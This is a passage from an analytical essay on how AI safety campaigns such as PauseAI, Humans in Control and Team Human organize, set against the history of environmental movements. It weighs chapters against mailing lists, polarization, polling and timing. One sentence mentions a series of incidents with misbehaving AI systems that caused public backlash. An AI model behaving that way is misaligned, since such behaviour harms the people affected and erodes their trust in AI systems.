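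The $44.4 million is 74 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Some of it paid for attacks on candidates the industry supported. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one new committee, Guardrails Alliance, had spent $1.2 million on such attacks by mid-October. Election spending can defeat an opponent in a single election, but it doesn't create local groups. Environmentalists made a similar choice in 2009, when they put advertising ahead of organizing.

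### Training people to lead

Critics said mailing-list groups trained nobody in civic leadership. Signing the Team Human pledge doesn't either, but volunteers in a local group can learn a good deal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who put her degree on hold to work on AI safety. As a PauseAI volunteer, she has handed out leaflets, organized media campaigns and given public presentations. She also helped organize an emergency protest when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

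Rehman is unusually committed, so her experience is weak evidence about the average volunteer. Even the Sierra Club's local leaders were lukewarm about how much they had learned from their work.

Humans in Control sensibly judges itself by whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that carry on without close direction from staff. In its announcement, it said it was too early to tell.

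Several leaders of the AI campaigns learned to organize in the climate movement. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of 350.org, took over Humans in Control from Gates in August 2026. Jeremy Ornstein, who led the San Francisco rally for Irreplaceable, was a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement from 2018 to 2022, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. This fits Skocpol's idea that associations train leaders whom other causes can use later. But these leaders were national organizers rather than local chapter treasurers. Their careers show that a movement can train professionals, a smaller benefit than the one she had in mind.

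### Constituents in the right districts

A grant-funded research institute has hardly any presence in most electoral districts. ControlAI and Team Human try to create that presence without chapters. Team Human uses signers' postal codes to send each signature to the signer's representative. If a million Americans signed, the average House district would have about 2,300 signers, five times EDF's average membership per district in 1990. But a legislator's staff would probably give the names little weight, because they know how little effort a signature takes.

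Letters and visits take more effort. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), by Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that representatives take personal contact from constituents very seriously. But the Republicans whom Citizens' Climate Lobby won over through such visits joined a caucus and mostly voted as before. The British parliamentarians who support ControlAI have likewise taken a position that carries little political risk until a government puts a bill before them.

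PauseAI met the same problem at a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026. It reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because it is one politician's remark and may have been a polite way to end the conversation, but it fits Skocpol's account of the climate bill.

Humans in Control is building in states that are likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, rather than in every district. In those states, a few dozen volunteers can question candidates who are still working out their positions. The group wants to make the next president more likely to act on AI in early 2029. This is an efficient way to use a small membership, but it will do less to influence Congress.

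Broader coverage would not cost much by the field's standards, though finding enough people who could lead chapters would be harder than finding the money. On Manifund, Humans in Control sought $75,000 for a student program with up to about ten campus chapters, or about $7,500 per chapter including training and administration. At that rate, a chapter in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $3.3 million, a third of one percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

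### Who turns up

The new AI campaigns seem to attract younger people than the environmental groups' mailings did, but not yet a cross-section of the country. Nineteen of the 22 sites that Irreplaceable listed before the walkout were colleges or universities. They included MIT and Brown but also Wayne State in Detroit and Salisbury University in Maryland. At SUNY Purchase, a senior studying computer science worried that AI would take entry-level coding jobs, and another thought AI was destroying people's ability to write.

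Irreplaceable's partners could broaden the base. National Nurses United represents people who work in hospitals, and Make the Road States organizes immigrants and working-class families. Team Human reaches far beyond college graduates through creators such as Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers. But some of its channels are most popular with children, who can't vote.

PauseAI US has recruited from a smaller group. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, once said its protests were small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting," as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* This suggests a difficulty for any group that recruits people who are already convinced. The Sierra Club could start with people who liked hiking and then teach them about dams. AI safety has no similar activity that people enjoy for its own sake and that also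 leads them toward the cause.

### Membership without the check

A list of signers has the features that Putnam and Skocpol disliked in mailing-list membership. Signers don't meet, and they have no say in what the staff do. They also don't pay, so the list lacks the two useful effects that mailing-list members' payments had.

Dues gave an organization some money of its own. At $25 each, 100,000 members bring in $2.5 million a year before costs. A list of 100,000 signers brings in nothing, so a patron still has to pay for the website and the staff. Some AI safety groups see value in small gifts. According to the October 2025 guide for donors, the Secure AI Project especially wanted donations of any size from individuals, because they would show a broader base of support.

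Staff could also tell from renewals whether members still cared. A signer who loses interest usually does nothing, so the name stays on the list. If 40 percent of the remaining supporters lose interest each year, only 36,000 people on a list of 100,000 are still interested after two years, but the list is no shorter. Members can't discipline an organization by leaving, which Hirschman called exit, if it doesn't notice that they have left. The Sierra Club's count of "champions" had the same weakness.

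Signers cost far less to find than members recruited by post. A mail group might pay $40 for each new member, while a popular video can reach millions of people for the cost of making it. If one in a hundred of 100,000 signers agreed to do regular work, a campaign would have 1,000 volunteers, more than three times the crowd at PauseAI's London protest. The high-engagement chapters Han studied used petitions to find volunteers in this way. But trained people have to phone the signers and give them something worth doing, and most of these campaigns are only starting to recruit such people.

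### Whether to seek a mass movement

Many people who work on AI safety don't want a mass movement, but Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, argued for one in a 2025 report. It described most AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy." The group's article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and politicians who are open to change. The group thought AI safety was short of nearly all of them, partly because most people enjoyed using chatbots.

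By the end of 2026, data centers and layoffs had given people grievances, and a series of incidents with misbehaving AI systems had caused a backlash. Candidates were competing to sound tough on AI companies. But money for organizing was still short, and no single leader had emerged. Social Change Lab's list is more useful for describing movements that succeeded than for predicting which will succeed, because most causes have grievances and some leaders and still fail.

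Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry, while some AI safety people still divide the companies into good and bad. EDF and NRDC's disappointing partnership with companies on the climate bill supports his view. Insiders' achievements on AI have also been fragile. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included a transparency regime.

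Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued against building an AI safety movement in September 2025. He expected it to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to promote misguided or unworkable proposals. He also thought moderate organizations would risk being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters." Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety work, agreed that an alliance with the wider anti-AI movement would be full of passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave concern about data centers' water use as an example.

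The walkout gave this prediction some support. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers," which has nothing to do with losing control of AI. But all 22 partners endorsed a freeze, a stronger demand than most professional AI safety groups will make. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report, had wondered whether such different groups could agree on a single goal, as climate groups agree on limiting warming. They agreed on a slogan within two months, but it didn't specify what a freeze would cover or who would enforce it.

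Rogers also thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. In response to the worry about crackpots, she says confrontational protesters can help moderate groups as well as hurt them. Insulate Britain made itself unpopular by blocking major roads, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing so much attention to home insulation that more moderate groups were able to win policy changes. But she says violence can bring down the whole movement. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

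An organization with real members has some protection against this. PauseAI forbids illegal activity, and Humans in Control trains volunteers and has them accept community agreements. A federation can withdraw a chapter's charter. A campaign that anyone can join by adding a name or hosting an event has much less control over what people do in its name. This is the easiest way to grow, but it is also the most exposed to Leicht's objection.

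### The fear of polarization

De Simone wants a large movement, but he told Transformer that AI must avoid what happened to climate change in the United States "at all costs." Irreplaceable's partners lean heavily to the left. The network that Anthropic funded supported candidates from both parties in the midterms. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the result may have had little to do with AI, but it leaves AI safety with more new allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

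In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that people worry too much about polarization. When a cause is really popular, he says, a politician who takes it up gains support and the cause loses none. He points out that President Trump backed down on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed a company's surveillance cameras, many conservatives said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

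Lovely's examples show that attacks from one party can force a president to drop an unpopular policy. They are weaker evidence that one party can adopt a new cause without putting off the other. Climate change, for instance, became a partisan issue despite rising public concern. Lovely limits his claim to issues that are both popular and prominent, however, and might answer that few voters ever cared much about the climate.

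The climate record also doesn't support the view that avoiding a mass movement prevents polarization. Republicans in Congress turned against environmental laws while professional staff ran the leading groups.

Some organizers have tried to include both the left and the right from the start. Humans First, a group that calls itself nonpartisan, put a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris in charge of its left-wing coalitions. Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, directs its conservative ones. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a polemic in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, still called the group a fake grassroots movement. It said that two people with jobs at the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group, and it stressed the center's funding from Dustin Moskovitz. Any group that depends on a few rich donors is open to this accusation, and only a large number of active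 members or small donors would refute it.

### How much voters care

Campaigners can draw on considerable public support. Team Human cites a September 2026 survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, in which 68 percent of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states.

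Wiblin reads the polls more cautiously. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He thinks it would have to be among the top two or three national priorities before a government would stop the race to superintelligence.

The exit poll doesn't contradict him, because a voter can call half a dozen issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The question also combined AI with data centers, and someone who dislikes a noisy building or a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on superintelligence. The ballot measures may also reflect local objections to data centers rather than concern about AI safety. If a town rejects a data center, the developer may just build it in the next county, which does nothing to make AI safer.

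Broad agreement can also disappear once opponents start to campaign, as they did against cap-and-trade. AI companies and their investors have begun spending too, so far with poor results. Gage reports that the main industry network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Hashim and Irwin concluded before the election that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation and that no amount of PAC money could overcome that. The election was an easy test of that claim, because the other party's candidates were losing almost everywhere.

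### Whether there is time for chapters

Chapters grow slowly, and many people in AI safety think they have only a few years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2026 that AI systems able to improve themselves fully were more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. Irreplaceable's regulations would arrive more than two years after that. The British campaign against the slave trade, which Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cites as a hopeful example, took 20 years to win its first major law.

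Some federations grew much faster. The Izaak Walton League formed nearly 300 chapters in three months of 1924, but it overspent heavily in those years. It also offered anglers the company of other anglers, and AI groups would have to offer something else instead.

How fast a snowflake grows depends on how long training takes and how many people drop out. If one organizer trains five volunteers, each of them trains five more, and each round takes six months, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 trained people after 18 months. If a round takes three months, the total is 19,530. But if half of each round's recruits quit before they train anyone, only about 400 remain. Humans in Control admits that in-person organizing may grow too slowly to matter in 2028, and it is also building remote programs.

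Forming a coalition of existing organizations is faster. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute helped start, has more than 50 member organizations and no individual members. A coalition can speak for nurses or churchgoers as soon as their organizations agree to join. But it has to work on what those organizations already care about, and they can leave when something else becomes more urgent.

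PauseAI argues that a disaster or a scare could suddenly make strict rules possible, and that only groups that already exist could take advantage of it. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show whether to build a mailing list or chapters. In the first days after a scare, a list of a million email addresses would produce more letters to Congress than a few hundred new chapters could. The chapters would matter more afterward, if companies spent the next several years trying to weaken the rules.
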